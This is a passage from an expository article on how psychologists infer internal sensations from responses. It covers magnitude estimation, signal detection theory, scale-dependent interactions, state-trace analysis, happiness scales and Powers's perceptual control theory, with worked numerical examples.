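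However, the prediction does not depend on m. Suppose the sensory exponents are k₁ for loudness and k₂ for brightness. A sound of intensity x₁ matches a light of intensity x₂ when the two sensations are equal, so that, apart from a constant,

x₁^k₁ = x₂^k₂, and therefore x₁ = x₂^(k₂/k₁)

The matching exponent is k₂/k₁. From numerical ratings, the experimenter has n₁ = k₁m and n₂ = k₂m, and predicts

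n₂/n₁ = k₂m / k₁m = k₂/k₁

The response exponent, m, cancels out of the predicted matching exponent. If loudness ratings have an exponent of 0.6 and brightness ratings 0.3, the predicted matching exponent is 0.3/0.6 = 0.5. The sensory exponents are 0.6 and 0.3 if m = 1, and 0.3 and 0.15 if m = 2, but their ratio is 0.5 in both cases. Attneave himself had made this point in 1962.

The cancellation doesn't require power functions. If a person uses numbers in the same way for both senses, a sound and a light that get the same number are equally strong, whatever function turns sensations into numbers. Matching data show only which sensations are equal, so any transformation that applies to both senses alike leaves the data unchanged. The data can't distinguish Stevens's law from Fechner's, because two sensations are equal exactly when their logarithms are. Successful matching can show that people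 don't use numbers very differently for sounds than for lights, but not that they use numbers linearly.

### Do people judge ratios at all?

The two-stage model assumes that people follow the experimenter's instructions, subtracting when asked for a difference and judging proportions when asked for a ratio. If Torgerson was right that people report the same perceived relation in both cases, this assumption is wrong.

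Michael Birnbaum and his colleagues tested this by looking at the order in which people ranked pairs, because ratios and differences can rank the same pairs differently. For example, the ratio of 4 to 1 is larger than that of 7 to 3, but the difference is smaller. If people use two operations, the order of some pairs should reverse when the instructions change from judging ratios to judging differences. Any increasing channel preserves the order of pairs, so it can't hide such a reversal.

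Birnbaum reanalysed nine experiments in which people had judged both the "ratio" and the "difference" for every pairing of stimuli from two sets. The experiments covered heaviness, loudness, pitch, the darkness of greys and dot patterns, how likeable people with various traits would be, and how far east or west American cities lie. In all nine, the two kinds of judgment put the pairs in nearly the same order, without the reversals that two operations would produce. A subtraction-only model fitted better than a two-operation model with m = 1.47 in every experiment. When Birnbaum let m vary, the two-operation model needed values above 3 in all but one case. Values that high make its predictions hard to distinguish from those of subtraction, and conflict with the measurements of the felt size of numbers.

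Birnbaum attributes the ratio pattern in "ratio" judgments to the examples in the instructions. A typical set tells people to say 100 if two stimuli are equal, 200 if one is twice the other, 400 for four times and 800 for eight times, with 50, 25 and 12.5 in the other direction. Each step in the list doubles the number, so someone who feels a difference of d = sⱼ − sᵢ steps and picks the corresponding example will report 100 · 2ᵈ. Since 2^(sⱼ − sᵢ) equals 2^sⱼ divided by 2^sᵢ, these answers fit a ratio model even though the person has only subtracted. People's judgments of the "easterliness" of cities also fitted the ratio model, even though a ratio of easterliness has no meaning because there is no natural zero.

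The examples in the instructions also affect how large people's ratings are. When the instructions for judging greys had examples from 25 to 400, the largest average rating was 531. With examples from 12.5 to 800, it was 735 for the same greys. Birnbaum therefore treats the response function as a product of the procedure and does not expect it to reveal how large numbers feel to people.

This argument requires a stimulus to produce the same sensation under both instructions. It also relies on failing to find a difference, and a small one could always have been missed. Even if people use only one operation, the argument doesn't show which, because of the same ambiguity between sums and products that arises in conjoint measurement. Birnbaum tried to resolve this ambiguity with more complex questions, such as how many times larger one difference is than another. People do seem to use two operations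 under these instructions, and the simplest account of all the judgments is that they compare single stimuli by subtraction. A critic can keep the ratio account by supposing that people reinterpret one of the complex tasks. Another group, however, concluded that people use both operations when judging the lengths of lines.

Luce raised a different objection in 2012, which Bernasconi and Seri summarise. In his theory of magnitude judgments, Torgerson's idea implies that people use numbers at face value, which experiments have firmly rejected. But the theory assumes that instructed ratios correspond to ratios of sensation, so someone who thinks people only subtract need not accept it.

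Birnbaum's challenge leaves the difference judgments of Curtis and colleagues largely unaffected, since both sides agree that people subtract when asked for differences. It raises more doubt about the ratings of single weights. If an exponential channel produced those ratings, the power law in them would imply that heaviness is logarithmic, because the exponential of n · ln x is xⁿ. But 10 and 16 grams have nearly the same ratio as 189 and 310 grams, so on a logarithmic scale the two differences should feel about equal, whereas the formula fitted to the difference judgments gives them ratings of about 3 and 34. A fixed exponential channel therefore can't explain both parts of the 1968 experiment, although one that changes with the task still could.

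### Testing the channel together with the rule

In another approach, functional measurement, Norman Anderson (not the Anderson who questioned theories of memory representation) asked people to judge combinations of stimuli, such as the average heaviness of two weights. He used the size of the ratings to test the combination rule and the channel together. If people average the weights and the channel is linear, changing the first weight from light to heavy adds the same amount to the rating whatever the second weight is. A plot with one line for each second weight then shows parallel lines.

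If the channel squares its input, the lines are no longer parallel. Suppose a light weight produces a sensation of 2 and a heavy one a sensation of 4. Two light weights average 2, one of each averages 3, and two heavy weights average 4, so squaring gives ratings of 4, 9 and 16. Replacing a light weight with a heavy one then adds 5 when the other weight is light and 7 when it is heavy, so the lines spread apart. David Weiss found this kind of divergence in 1972 when people gave magnitude estimates of averages. Ratings on a scale with a fixed number of categories tend to produce lines that are closer to parallel, which Anderson took as a reason to prefer such scales.

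Parallel lines show that the rule and the channel fit together, but they do not establish either one separately. If people multiplied the two sensations and then reported the logarithm of the product, the lines would also be parallel. Anderson replied that such a coincidence would be unlikely, and even less likely if one rating method gave the expected pattern for many different tasks. This reasonably supports a linear channel, but only if there is an independent reason to expect averaging or addition.

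### Experiments on the response scale

None of these methods shows directly what people do with the numbers. Mertens, Mertens and Lerche (2021), in *On the difficulty to think in ratios*, examined one likely problem. If the reference light is rated 10, ratings for dimmer lights must fit between 0 and 10, while ratings for brighter lights have no upper limit. A light one hundredth as bright as the reference should get 0.1, and a light a hundred times as bright should get 1,000. They suspected that people think of distances from 10 instead, and so use the whole lower part of the scale for dim lights but avoid very large numbers for bright ones.

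In their first experiment, 20 people rated the same eight lights twice, once in the usual way and once with the scale reversed, so that darker lights got larger numbers. If a light is rated 10, a person who thinks in ratios would rate one twice as bright 20 on the usual scale and 5 on the reversed scale. Converting the reversed ratings back should then give the original ones, but the converted ratings were more extreme for the brightest light and less extreme for the darkest. On each scale, the more extreme judgments were for the lights that people had to fit between 0 and 10. Because the same people saw the same lights both times, the natural explanation is that they used numbers differently.

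The other two experiments removed the lower part of the scale. People first said whether a stimulus was brighter or darker than the reference, then gave a number above 10 to show how much. With 34 people in two groups, the brightness exponent was 0.44 under the standard method and 0.55 under the new one. With 36 people judging the redness of a colour, the exponents were 1.99 and 1.73 respectively. Both exponents were closer to 1 under the new method, but the uncertainty intervals of the two methods overlap, so this change is less certain than the change in the ratings of weak stimuli. For the least saturated red, for example, the average rating was about 0.14 under the standard method and 3.8 under the new one.

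According to the study's abstract, the brightness data from the new method suggested a linear function. Mertens and colleagues qualify this in a footnote, noting that their linear function had a free constant and their power function did not. When they added a constant to the power function, it fitted better than the straight line, with an exponent of 0.82. The new method also still relies on ratios, because its instructions tell people to answer 20 for both "twice as bright" and "twice as dark". To compare the methods, they also converted a rating of 20 for a darker light to 5, which is correct only if the person meant a ratio. So the study shows that number ratings depend on the response scale, but it doesn't establish that the new scale gives the true sensory exponent.

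Removing the reference may not solve the problem. Mertens and colleagues argue that people then choose their own reference and face the same difficulty. In *Pervasiveness and magnitude of context effects*, Foley, Cross and O'Reilly (1990) had people judge the areas of triangles without a standard and concluded that these "absolute" estimates are relative too.

A more formal line of tests began in 1996, when the mathematical psychologist Louis Narens set out the conditions under which people's numbers could be taken at face value. Suppose a person told to make a stimulus p times as strong multiplies the sensation by some factor W(p). If the person is told to double a loudness and then triple the result, the sensation is multiplied by W(2) · W(3). Tripling first gives the same product, so the order should not matter, whatever W is. Narens called this condition commutativity. His second condition,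 multiplicativity, is that the two steps should have the same effect as a single sixfold increase, so W(2) · W(3) = W(6).

If the response exponent is m, then W(p) = p^(1/m), and both conditions hold for every m. Passing the second test would therefore not show that m = 1, but failing it would rule out every power function of this form, including Stevens's linear channel. Bernasconi and Seri report that experiments have rejected multiplicativity in every domain tested, including loudness, brightness, contrast, the size of circles and the perception of time.

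Ellermeier and colleagues extended the tests to judgments across two senses. Twenty people adjusted a burst of noise to be, for example, three times as loud as a grey square was bright, and then adjusted a square relative to the noise they had chosen. They also did this in the opposite direction. The order of the "twice" and "three times" steps made a significant difference in 7 of 40 individual tests, compared with the two or so expected by chance at the usual 5 per cent level. For most people, the order made no significant difference.

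Multiplicativity did worse. The tests compared "twice" followed by "three times" with "equal" followed by "six times", because a single "six times" step would have ended in the wrong sense. The outcomes differed significantly in 17 of the 40 tests, and all but six people failed at least once. The sequence with "six times" tended to end higher. Both sequences have two steps, so even a power function with an unknown constant in front would have passed. In the failed tests, therefore, the use of numbers doesn't seem to follow a power function at all.

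This is evidence against both Stevens's assumption and the exact formula that Curtis and colleagues fitted. But their method does not strictly need that formula. If people subtract when they judge differences, the order of the rated differences by itself limits how sensation can grow with weight, whatever the shape of the channel.

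## How are ability and response habits separated in choices and ratings?

Yes-or-no answers avoid differences in how people use numbers, but they still depend on how readily a person says yes. Suppose two people listen for a faint tone that is present on half the trials. When the tone is present, one says yes 84 per cent of the time and the other 93 per cent. The second person may hear better, or may just say yes more readily. The trials without a tone help distinguish these explanations, because a habit of saying yes produces more wrong answers on those trials.

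### Signal detection theory

Signal detection theory assumes that every trial gives the listener some amount of internal evidence for a tone. The evidence varies randomly, even in silence. In the standard version it follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, whose mean is 0 without a tone and d′ with one. The listener says yes when the evidence exceeds a criterion k. Saying yes to a tone is a hit, and saying yes to silence is a false alarm. If Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z, the two rates are

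hit rate H = Φ(d′ − k)

false-alarm rate F = Φ(−k)

Writing z(p) for the inverse of Φ, we can solve for the sensitivity d′ and for c, the distance of the criterion from the midpoint between the two distributions:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

A negative c means that the listener is lenient, which is to say, quick to say yes. With false alarms included, the two listeners look like this:

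| Listener | H | F | z(H) | z(F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.84 | 0.16 | 1.0 | −1.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Lenient | 0.93 | 0.31 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 2.0 | −0.5 |

They hear equally well. The lenient listener is in fact right slightly less often, on 81 per cent of trials against 84.

These formulas turn almost any pair of rates into a d′ and a c, so a single pair can't show whether the theory is true. To test it, an experimenter has to move the criterion while keeping the tone the same, for instance by paying more for hits or by asking people how confident they are and treating each step of confidence as a separate criterion. Plotting hits against false alarms then gives a curve called the receiver operating characteristic (ROC). Under a rival theory, people either detect the tone or guess. The neutral listener would then detect 81 per cent of the tones, and guessing yes more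 often, until false alarms reach 0.31, would raise the hit rate only to 0.87, whereas signal detection theory predicts 0.93.

The curve also tests the assumption that the evidence is equally variable with and without a tone. If it is, then z(H) = z(F) + d′, and a plot of z(H) against z(F) is a straight line with a slope of 1. If the evidence instead has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.25 when there is a tone, the slope is 0.8. The usual formula then gives a d′ of 2.0 with the criterion at 2 but 1.6 with the criterion at 0, so a listener who only became more lenient would seem to have lost sensitivity.

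Even a complete ROC doesn't determine the scale of the evidence, because applying the same increasing function to the evidence and the criterion leaves the ROC unchanged. Assuming normal distributions therefore means assuming that some scale exists on which both distributions are normal, and d′ is a distance on that scale.

### When perception and strategy shift together

The criterion has a subtler ambiguity. Suppose people say whether a dot lies above or below a line, and the experimenter plots the share of "up" answers against the dot's true height x. This plot is called a psychometric function. If an illusion adds b to the apparent height, the criterion is k and the noise has standard deviation σ, then

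P("up") = Φ((x + b − k) / σ)

The formula contains only the difference b − k, so an illusion that makes the dot look one unit higher shifts the curve by the same amount as a criterion one unit lower, and neither changes the slope. *Sensory and decision-making processes underlying perceptual adaptation* explains that signal detection theory gives the position of the criterion relative to the internal responses, but not the absolute position of either. A change in c is therefore not necessarily a change in response habits.

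A deliberate bias might be detectable because it flattens the psychometric curve. An artificial criterion could be harder to hold steady than a natural one, and a criterion that varies between trials acts like extra noise, which would make the curve shallower. *Observers can voluntarily shift their psychometric functions without losing sensitivity* (Morgan, Dillenburger and colleagues, 2011) tested this with three experienced observers, two of whom were co-authors. On each trial, the observers saw three fuzzy patches in a row for a fifth of a second and judged whether the middle one was too high or too low or, in a second task, too far left or right. In the biased sessions, they answered normally when they were sure and always pressed the same button when they weren't.

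The curves' midpoints shifted significantly, as intended, in all five comparisons (three in the vertical task and two in the horizontal one), and none of the slopes changed significantly. For one observer in the vertical task, the midpoint went from −0.57 to 1.00 per cent of the distance between patches, while the estimated noise went from 2.11 to 2.29. The observers could also learn a new criterion from feedback that scored their answers against a displaced midpoint, and the slope changed significantly in only one of five cases.

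A simple model explains why the slope can stay the same. If a person says "up" whenever the evidence is weak, and otherwise goes by its direction, they say "down" only when the downward evidence is strong, which is the same as having a lower criterion. In a simulation by Morgan and colleagues, the region of uncertainty could extend to two standard deviations without changing the slope.

The estimated noise was higher in the biased sessions in four of the five comparisons, by about 7 to 15 per cent, so the experiment doesn't prove that a bias leaves the noise unchanged. With three observers, a small real increase could easily have gone undetected. But an increase that small would rarely expose a bias in other experiments. Morgan and colleagues had in mind work such as a 2010 study in which people imagined a moving pattern and then judged a real one. The curve shifted by less than 30 per cent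 of the noise, well within what an observer could produce at will.

García Pérez and Alcalá Quintana (2013), in *Shifts of the psychometric function*, showed theoretically that the problem is inherent in judging one stimulus at a time. They also considered adding a third response, "can't tell", which removes the need for a rule for guessing. If people use this response equally readily on both sides of the point where the dot looks level, the middle of the "can't tell" range gives b. If they need more evidence to say "up" than to say "down", the middle shifts and the ambiguity returns.

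Comparing two stimuli works better in some cases. Suppose watching a moving pattern changes perception on only one side of the visual field. The experimenter shows a test stimulus on each side, asks which moves faster, and repeats the experiment with the pattern on the other side. A preference for answering "left" shifts the response curves from both runs in the same direction, whereas a perceptual change shifts them in opposite directions, so half the distance between the curves is the size of the perceptual change. The design can still fail if the observer favours whichever side had the pattern. Morgan and colleagues therefore wanted precautions like those of a clinical trial, with neither the observers nor the experimenter knowing the expected result.

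### Interactions that depend on the scale

Psychologists also compare average scores across conditions, and here an unknown channel can create or hide an interaction, which is when the effect of one factor depends on another. Take the average number of words people recall after little or much practice, with or without a hint:

| | Little practice | Much practice |
|---|---|---|
| No hint | 1 | 2 |
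| Hint | 2 | 4 |

The hint adds one word after little practice and two after much, so it seems to help practised people more. On a base-2 logarithmic scale, the four averages become 0, 1, 1 and 2, and the hint adds exactly 1 at both levels of practice. If we replace each average x with −1/x, which is also an increasing function, the averages become −1, −0.5, −0.5 and −0.25, and the hint helps practised people less.

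Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, warned memory researchers about this. Recall scores matter to them as a sign of something else, such as how much information a person has stored, and theories rarely specify more than that better memory gives higher scores. With only that assumption, he argued, the interactions that can be trusted are crossovers, in which the direction of an effect changes. Suppose the table had been:

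| | Little practice | Much practice |
|---|---|---|
| No hint | 1 | 2 |
| Hint | 4 | 3 |

Practice now helps without a hint and hurts with one. Any increasing function keeps 2 above 1 and 3 below 4, so the effect of practice stays positive in the first row and negative in the second. Additivity requires the two effects to be equal, so no increasing function can make them additive.

But the crossover table has its own scale problem. Averaged over the two rows, practice has no effect on the raw scores, but the average effect is negative if we square the scores and positive if we take logarithms. Garcia-Marques, Garcia-Marques and Brauer (2014), in *Buy three but get only two*, say more generally that the smallest of the three effects in a two-by-two design (the two average effects and the interaction) is always uninterpretable. This is because the smallest effect always compares the highest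 and lowest cells with the middle two, and stretching one end of the scale can shift the difference in either direction.

Knowing the channel's rough shape can be enough to show that an interaction is real. Loftus considered channels that flatten out, so that each further gain in memory adds less to the score. Undoing such a channel stretches differences between high scores more than differences between low ones. The interaction in the first table, where the hint adds more at the high end, would then exist in memory too, and be larger there than in the scores. But if the hint had added less at the high end, the flattening alone might have explained the interaction.

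Interactions that a change of scale could remove are a common problem in practice. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, point out that all recall scores approach zero if people wait long enough. A large initial difference between two groups must therefore shrink, even if both groups lose what they have stored at the same rate. They classified the 66 significant two-by-two interactions in the 2008 volume of the journal *Psychology and Aging* and found only four clear crossovers. Another 42 were borderline because one factor seemed to have no effect in one condition, which is hard to establish statistically. When they showed a removable interaction to 100 people, mostly psychology students and staff, only four recognised the problem.

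### State-trace analysis

In 1979 Donald Bamber proposed a method that needs no assumption about the shape of the channels. It uses two outputs, such as scores for recalling words and for recognising them, and plots one against the other across conditions. If both depend on a single internal state s, then

y₁ = g₁(s) and y₂ = g₂(s), so y₂ = g₂(g₁⁻¹(y₁))

The points must all lie on one curve for any g₂ and any invertible g₁. If both channels are increasing, the curve only rises. If recall rises from 30 to 35 per cent between two conditions while recognition falls from 75 to 70 per cent, a single state with increasing channels can't have produced both changes. The ROC is a special case, with false alarms and hits as the two outputs. The neutral and lenient listeners lie on the same curve because they differ only in their criterion.

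This is a stricter test than the usual evidence for separate processes, which is that some factor affects one task but not another. A single process could produce that pattern if one task were so easy that everybody got full marks. *State-trace analysis — Misrepresented and misunderstood* (2020) describes a state-trace reanalysis by Stephens, Matzke and Hayes, in which one underlying variable could account for many results in reasoning and category learning previously taken as evidence for distinct processes.

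The inference from a single curve to a single variable is weaker, because two variables that are free to change can produce any pattern, including a single curve. *Multiple latent variables but functionally dependent output mappings* describes another way this can happen. If both tasks depend only on, say, the sum of attention and memory, the points lie on one curve even though two variables affect performance.

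A single variable can also produce a curve that rises and then falls. Ashby and Bamber (2022), in *State trace analysis*, give an example in which people sort objects that vary in two features, and only the share of attention they give the first feature changes. If one task requires only the first feature, more attention to it always helps. If another requires both equally, more attention to the first feature helps until attention is evenly split, then hurts. Changing this one variable therefore produces the kind of reversal that would rule out a single state with increasing channels.

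This is harder with real data. If each recall and recognition score in the example above came from 100 answers, the standard error of a difference between two recall scores would be about 7 percentage points, so the reversal could easily be due to chance. Most statistical tests for this assume increasing channels. Ashby and Bamber note that without that assumption, it is hard to tell from a few points whether they lie on two separate curves or on one bent curve with a gap in the middle. A rising line may also be only part of a curve that bends outside the range of the experiment.

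Researchers dispute how much the method shows about the mind. Ashby (2014), in *Is state-trace analysis an appropriate tool*, objected that a model with one changing parameter can generate any plot, so no plot by itself supports a conclusion about the number of parameters or cognitive systems. Ashby and Bamber later accepted conclusions about the number of parameters under mild conditions, mainly that the outputs change continuously and that different parameter values never give the same pair of outputs. They still reject any conclusion about the number of systems, because a model with one changing parameter could have one system or 27. That seems right, because the plot shows only how many things varied in the experiment and can't reveal a system that stayed constant.

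### Happiness surveys

The methods above compare conditions by their order, but in surveys the channel can change the order of two averages, because it transforms each person's state before the researcher averages. Two people with states of 3 average 3, while two people with states of 1 and 4 average 2.5. If the channel cubes each state, the averages become 27 and 32.5, so the second pair now has the higher average.

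Happiness surveys have this problem because people choose from a few ordered answers, such as "not too happy", "pretty happy" and "very happy". Consider two invented towns, and suppose that everyone has the same boundaries between answers. The ordered probit model, a common method for such data, assumes that happiness is normally distributed in each town. We can set the boundaries at 0 and 1 and work out the mean and spread that would give each town's answers. We can also suppose that true happiness is the exponential of this quantity, which moves the boundaries to 1 and 2.72 and leaves every answer unchanged:

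| | Not too happy | Pretty happy | Very happy | Mean if normal | Mean if exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town A | 20% | 50% | 30% | 0.62 | 2.42 |
| Town B | 30% | 41% | 29% | 0.49 | 2.50 |

Town A has fewer unhappy people and more very happy ones, but town B is happier on average on the second scale. This is because town B's estimated happiness is more spread out, and the exponential gives great weight to the few people at the very top.

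Bond and Lang (2019) show in *The sad truth about happiness scales* that a transformation of this kind can reverse the ranking from an ordered probit unless the two groups have exactly equal variances. If x is normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the mean of e^(ax) is e^(aμ + a²σ²/2). As a grows, the variance term dominates, so the more variable group eventually has the higher mean. If that group already ranked higher, using −e^(−ax) with a large enough a gives it the lower mean.

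Bond and Lang applied this to nine well-known topics, including how happiness relates to age, marriage, children and disability, and how it compares between countries. In all nine, plausible transformations reversed the standard results. In an earlier version of the work, they found that the choice between a normal and a lognormal distribution determined whether men had become happier relative to women and whether the Easterlin paradox held, meaning that people don't become happier as their country grows richer.

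How worrying this is depends on which scales are believable. In the example, town A stays ahead unless a is above about 0.8. Someone defending the usual ranking therefore only has to show that the scale isn't too strongly curved, not that it is linear. Evidence about how people use the answers could in principle settle that. Response times might help, since people tend to answer faster when their state is far from a boundary, so the times might show how many of the "very happy" are just above it.

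Another option is to compare medians. An increasing transformation never changes which of two people is happier, so it can't change which group's median is higher. Town A's median is higher on both scales, at 0.62 versus 0.49 on the first and 1.85 versus 1.63 on the second. But both medians fall within the "pretty happy" range, and the answers alone don't show where, so the ranking still relies on the assumption that some common scale makes happiness normal in both towns. A median also measures something different from a mean, so someone who cares about total happiness can't simply substitute it.

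Medians also don't help if the two groups understand the answers differently. The people of town B may need to feel happier before they call themselves "very happy", just as a strict listener needs more evidence to say yes. Bond and Lang's tests consistently rejected the assumption that people share one way of reporting. Signal detection theory can separate a strict listener from a poor one because the experimenter knows when there was a tone, but a survey has no record of how happy people really were.

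## What does behaviour reveal when a system's output affects its own input?

In much of ordinary behaviour, people change what they sense by acting. A driver who turns the wheel sees the road swing across the windscreen, and turns the wheel again in response. Rating a light or answering a survey creates no such loop, because the answer does not change the light or the person's happiness. An experimenter who disturbs a loop like the driver's and records the output may learn almost nothing about the internal mapping f, even if they know the output channel g exactly.

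### How the internal mapping drops out

In the linear example at the start, doubling the system's strength F barely changed the relation between disturbance and output, while halving the environment's effect B nearly doubled it. Powers showed that the same happens when both functions are curved. Let b be the feedback function, which gives the amount that the output takes away from the input, and let d be the effect of the disturbance on the input:

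y = f(x)

x = d − b(y)

Without feedback, b(y) is zero and y = f(d), so a plot of output against disturbance shows f. With feedback, write x* and y* for the values at which the system settles when there is no disturbance. Let F now stand for the average slope of f between x* and the present input, and B for the average slope of b between y* and the present output. These slopes can change with the disturbance, but the following equations are exact:

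x − x* = d / (1 + FB)

b(y) − b(y*) = d · FB / (1 + FB)

If FB is large, the input hardly moves from x*, and the output changes by whatever amount cancels the disturbance. Since b(y*) = −x*, this gives

y ≈ b⁻¹(d − x*)

The plot now shows the inverse of the feedback function, and the only trace of f is the resting value x*. Here are two very different systems, each with a disturbance of 1 and then 8:

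| System | Outputs without feedback | Outputs if b(y) = y | Outputs if b(y) = y³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| y = 50x | 50 and 400 | 0.98 and 7.84 | 0.99 and 2.00 |
| y = 50x + 5,000x³ | 5,050 and 2,560,400 | 0.98 and 7.91 | 0.99 and 2.00 |

Although the two systems are unmistakably different without feedback, their outputs differ by less than 1 per cent with it, and the environment determines whether the output grows about eightfold or only doubles.

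Powers gave the example of a bird that can't move its eyes within its head. When a bug crosses its view, the bird turns its head to follow, and a plot of head angle against the bug's position is almost perfectly straight. The line is straight because one degree of head movement shifts the image on the retina exactly as far as one degree of bug movement does. It doesn't show that a precisely calibrated chain of causes runs from the retina to the neck muscles. If the head followed the bug perfectly, the image would stay still on the retina, and such a chain would have no stimulus to start it. The bird's own f could be curved, and could change over time, without affecting the plot as long as it stayed steep.

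The same reasoning applies to animals that press a lever for food. Suppose a rat gets one pellet for every n presses and keeps its food supply at 2 pellets a minute. It must press 20 times a minute if n is 10 and 60 times if n is 30, so a harder schedule produces faster pressing. If the experimenter also drops free pellets into the dish at 0.5 a minute, the rat with n = 10 needs only 15 presses a minute, and at 2 free pellets a minute it should stop. Powers considered both predictions consistent with known results, except on schedules so demanding that the effort becomes a disturbance. These calculations use only one fact about the rat, that it keeps its supply at 2 pellets a minute, so its pressing can change without any change in how the animal works.

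Treating the loop as a series of separate stimuli and responses doesn't reveal f. Suppose F = 30, B = 1 and the disturbance is 1. Calculated in turns, an input of 1 gives an output of 30, the next input is −29, the next output is −870, and the values keep growing in magnitude. Real people don't behave like this because their limbs take time to move, so Powers let the output go only a fraction of the way to its new value at each step. With a fraction of 1/31, the output reaches 0.968 in one step and stays there, which is the same answer as before. Any fraction below 2/31 eventually leads to the same output.

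### Powers's tracking experiments

Powers demonstrated the effect with practised participants who held a stick and watched a cursor, a short bar on a screen. Sixty times a second, a computer set the cursor's height to the sum of the stick's position and a slowly varying random number, the disturbance. Participants could see the disturbance only through its effect on the cursor. Because the computer added the two, participants had to move the stick in the opposite direction to the disturbance to cancel it.

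When Powers asked people to keep the cursor level with the centre of the screen, it strayed by about 2 per cent of the full scale, and the stick's movements were a mirror image of the disturbance. Powers estimated the loop gain from simulations that matched these data. People did equally well when he let them choose a different height. They could also keep the cursor moving in a slow rhythm they chose. The stick moved in the same rhythm when there was no disturbance, but it moved irregularly when there was one, even though the cursor kept its rhythm. With the disturbance present, an observer who recorded only the stick would have missed the rhythm.

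Powers then inserted a cubic function between the stick and the cursor, so that the stick had about a third as much effect near the centre as at the edges. In a plot of stick position against disturbance, people's movements followed the inverse of this cubic. Most noticed no difference. In a more extreme version, the effect of the stick reversed near the centre, which made the feedback there positive. Some people complained that the stick was broken, but they learned to jump across this region and followed the predicted curve everywhere else. A computer model produced the same behaviour whether its f was linear or curved, so the curve in the data gave no evidence about the shape of f in people.

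Correlations are a misleading guide to causes in these experiments. The correlation between the stick and the disturbance was typically above 0.99 in magnitude, while the cursor's correlation with either was usually below 0.1. Yet people could respond to the disturbance only by watching the cursor. Powers's data suggested that the stick's position depended on the accumulated error and not just the current error, which helps explain the low correlation between cursor and stick. If a person moves the stick at a velocity proportional to the error, the error will be almost uncorrelated with the stick's position, because the position of a stick that wanders back and forth has almost no correlation with its velocity over a long run.

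Jordon (1988) tested whether onlookers would recognise what a person in such a task was doing. They watched one symbol that an operator was holding steady and another that showed the operator's mouse movements, then chose which better represented the operator's behaviour. Of 80 people who watched continuous tracking, 87.5 per cent chose the mouse symbol, as did 80 per cent of another 80 who saw the operator let go of the mouse for the middle minute. In a second experiment, with 40 people in each group, the onlookers could use a joystick to push one of the symbols. Of these, 70 per cent chose the mouse symbol with continuous tracking and 52.5 per cent with the interruption. The question is somewhat ambiguous, since moving the mouse was also part of the operator's behaviour, but the lower shares in the second experiment suggest that interfering with a controlled variable makes it easier to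 recognise.

### The test for the controlled variable

Powers turned this kind of interference into a method for finding out what a system controls. The investigator guesses which variable the system controls, disturbs it, and works out how much it would vary if the system's actions were unrelated to the disturbance. If the variable varies much less than that, the system is probably stabilising it.

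Suppose the stick and the disturbance each contribute a variance of 1 to the cursor's height. If they are independent, the height should have a variance of 2. If their correlation is instead −0.99, the variance is 2 − 1.98 = 0.02, a hundredth of the variance in the independent case.

Powers tried this with four cursors on the screen, each with its own random disturbance. The stick moved the first and third cursors one way and the second and fourth the opposite way. He asked people to pick any cursor and hold it steady. His measure of stability is zero if behaviour has no stabilising effect and negative if it does. It was typically between −4 and −9 for the chosen cursor. For the others, it ranged from −1 to 1 in short runs and was close to zero in ten-minute runs.

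A variable can also be stable because it depends on something else that the system controls. The second part of the test therefore checks whether the system must sense the variable to keep it stable. When Powers covered the chosen cursor with cardboard, people lost control of it, while covering the other cursors made no difference.

The controlled variable need not be a simple physical quantity. When people were asked to keep some other aspect of the display constant, they eventually found they could keep two cursors level with each other while both moved up and down, or keep three in a straight line. Powers counted at least 16 aspects they could control, including the positions of the four single cursors. The stick always affected all of them, so neither the apparatus nor the stick's movements determined which one a person would control.

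The test can show that people control the brightness of a lamp and not, say, its colour. But as with matching across the senses, it can't show whether they sense brightness on a linear or a logarithmic scale.

### When the loop does reveal the system

The internal mapping disappears from the data only when the loop gain is large. Doubling F barely changes the slope of output against disturbance at a gain of 30, but raises it by 33 per cent at a gain of 1 and by 83 per cent at a gain of 0.1. Data from a weak loop therefore contain a good deal of information about f, although an investigator still has to allow for the feedback.

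The loop also counteracts fast disturbances less effectively. If a person moves the stick at a speed proportional to the error, the gain is inversely proportional to the frequency of the disturbance. If the gain is 10 for a disturbance with a ten-second cycle, the cursor moves about 10 per cent as far as it would if the person did nothing. With a one-second cycle, the gain is only 1 and the cursor moves about 71 per cent as far. Delays in seeing and moving change these numbers further. Powers deliberately kept his disturbances below about 0.2 cycles per second, and his equations describe only behaviour slow enough for the loop to settle. Engineers who want to identify how a human pilot responds use faster disturbances because the loop counteracts them less.

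Even a strong and slow loop reveals the reference value x*, the value at which the system holds its input. In the lever example, a single observation without free food gives the reference value of 2 pellets a minute, which then predicts the rat's pressing on other schedules. If the reference changes over time, as when people moved the cursor in a rhythm, the input shows the change. The loop also reveals which variable the system controls, and how closely. For some purposes these facts matter more than the exact form of f, since they show the system's goal.

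Powers went further and claimed that the basis of experimental psychology fails for systems whose output affects their input. He believed that a person's actions always affect the relevant stimuli in normal circumstances, which seems too strong. When a person assigns a number to a light and the experimenter has already chosen the next light, the answer has no effect on what the person sees. Such experiments have the problems of an unknown output channel, but they avoid the behavioural illusion. The illusion is a serious risk when people can act on the quantity that the experimenter is disturbing.

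### Behaviour that looks like prediction

A good control system can appear to predict disturbances that it only corrects. In his early experiments, Powers disturbed the cursor with a regular wave, and a critic suggested that people had memorised it. He switched to random disturbances that changed with each run. The stick movements still mirrored them closely, so accurate compensation does not require knowing the disturbance in advance.

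People trying to catch a moving object often seem to run to the place where it will land. *The power law as behavioral illusion* (Marken and Shaffer, 2018) describes an earlier study in which people chased toy helicopters. The researchers compared people's movements with those of computer models that each controlled a different aspect of what the person saw. Most researchers had assumed that people control the vertical acceleration of the object's image, but the results suggested that they controlled its vertical velocity, among other things. A person who keeps this velocity at a chosen value will move towards the helicopter without calculating where it is going.

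This doesn't show that people never predict. They may well learn a regular disturbance and also correct the remaining error. Hiding the cursor for a few seconds is one way to test this, because a person who has learned the pattern can keep moving the stick correctly for a while, but a person who only corrects errors can't. The disagreement is also partly about the word "prediction". Parr (2025), discussing theories in which movement arises from the brain's predictions, uses it for what a generative model would lead one to expect, which need not be a forecast of the future. Evidence that a person isn't forecasting a disturbance therefore doesn't refute a theory that uses the word in this sense.

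### The speed-curvature law

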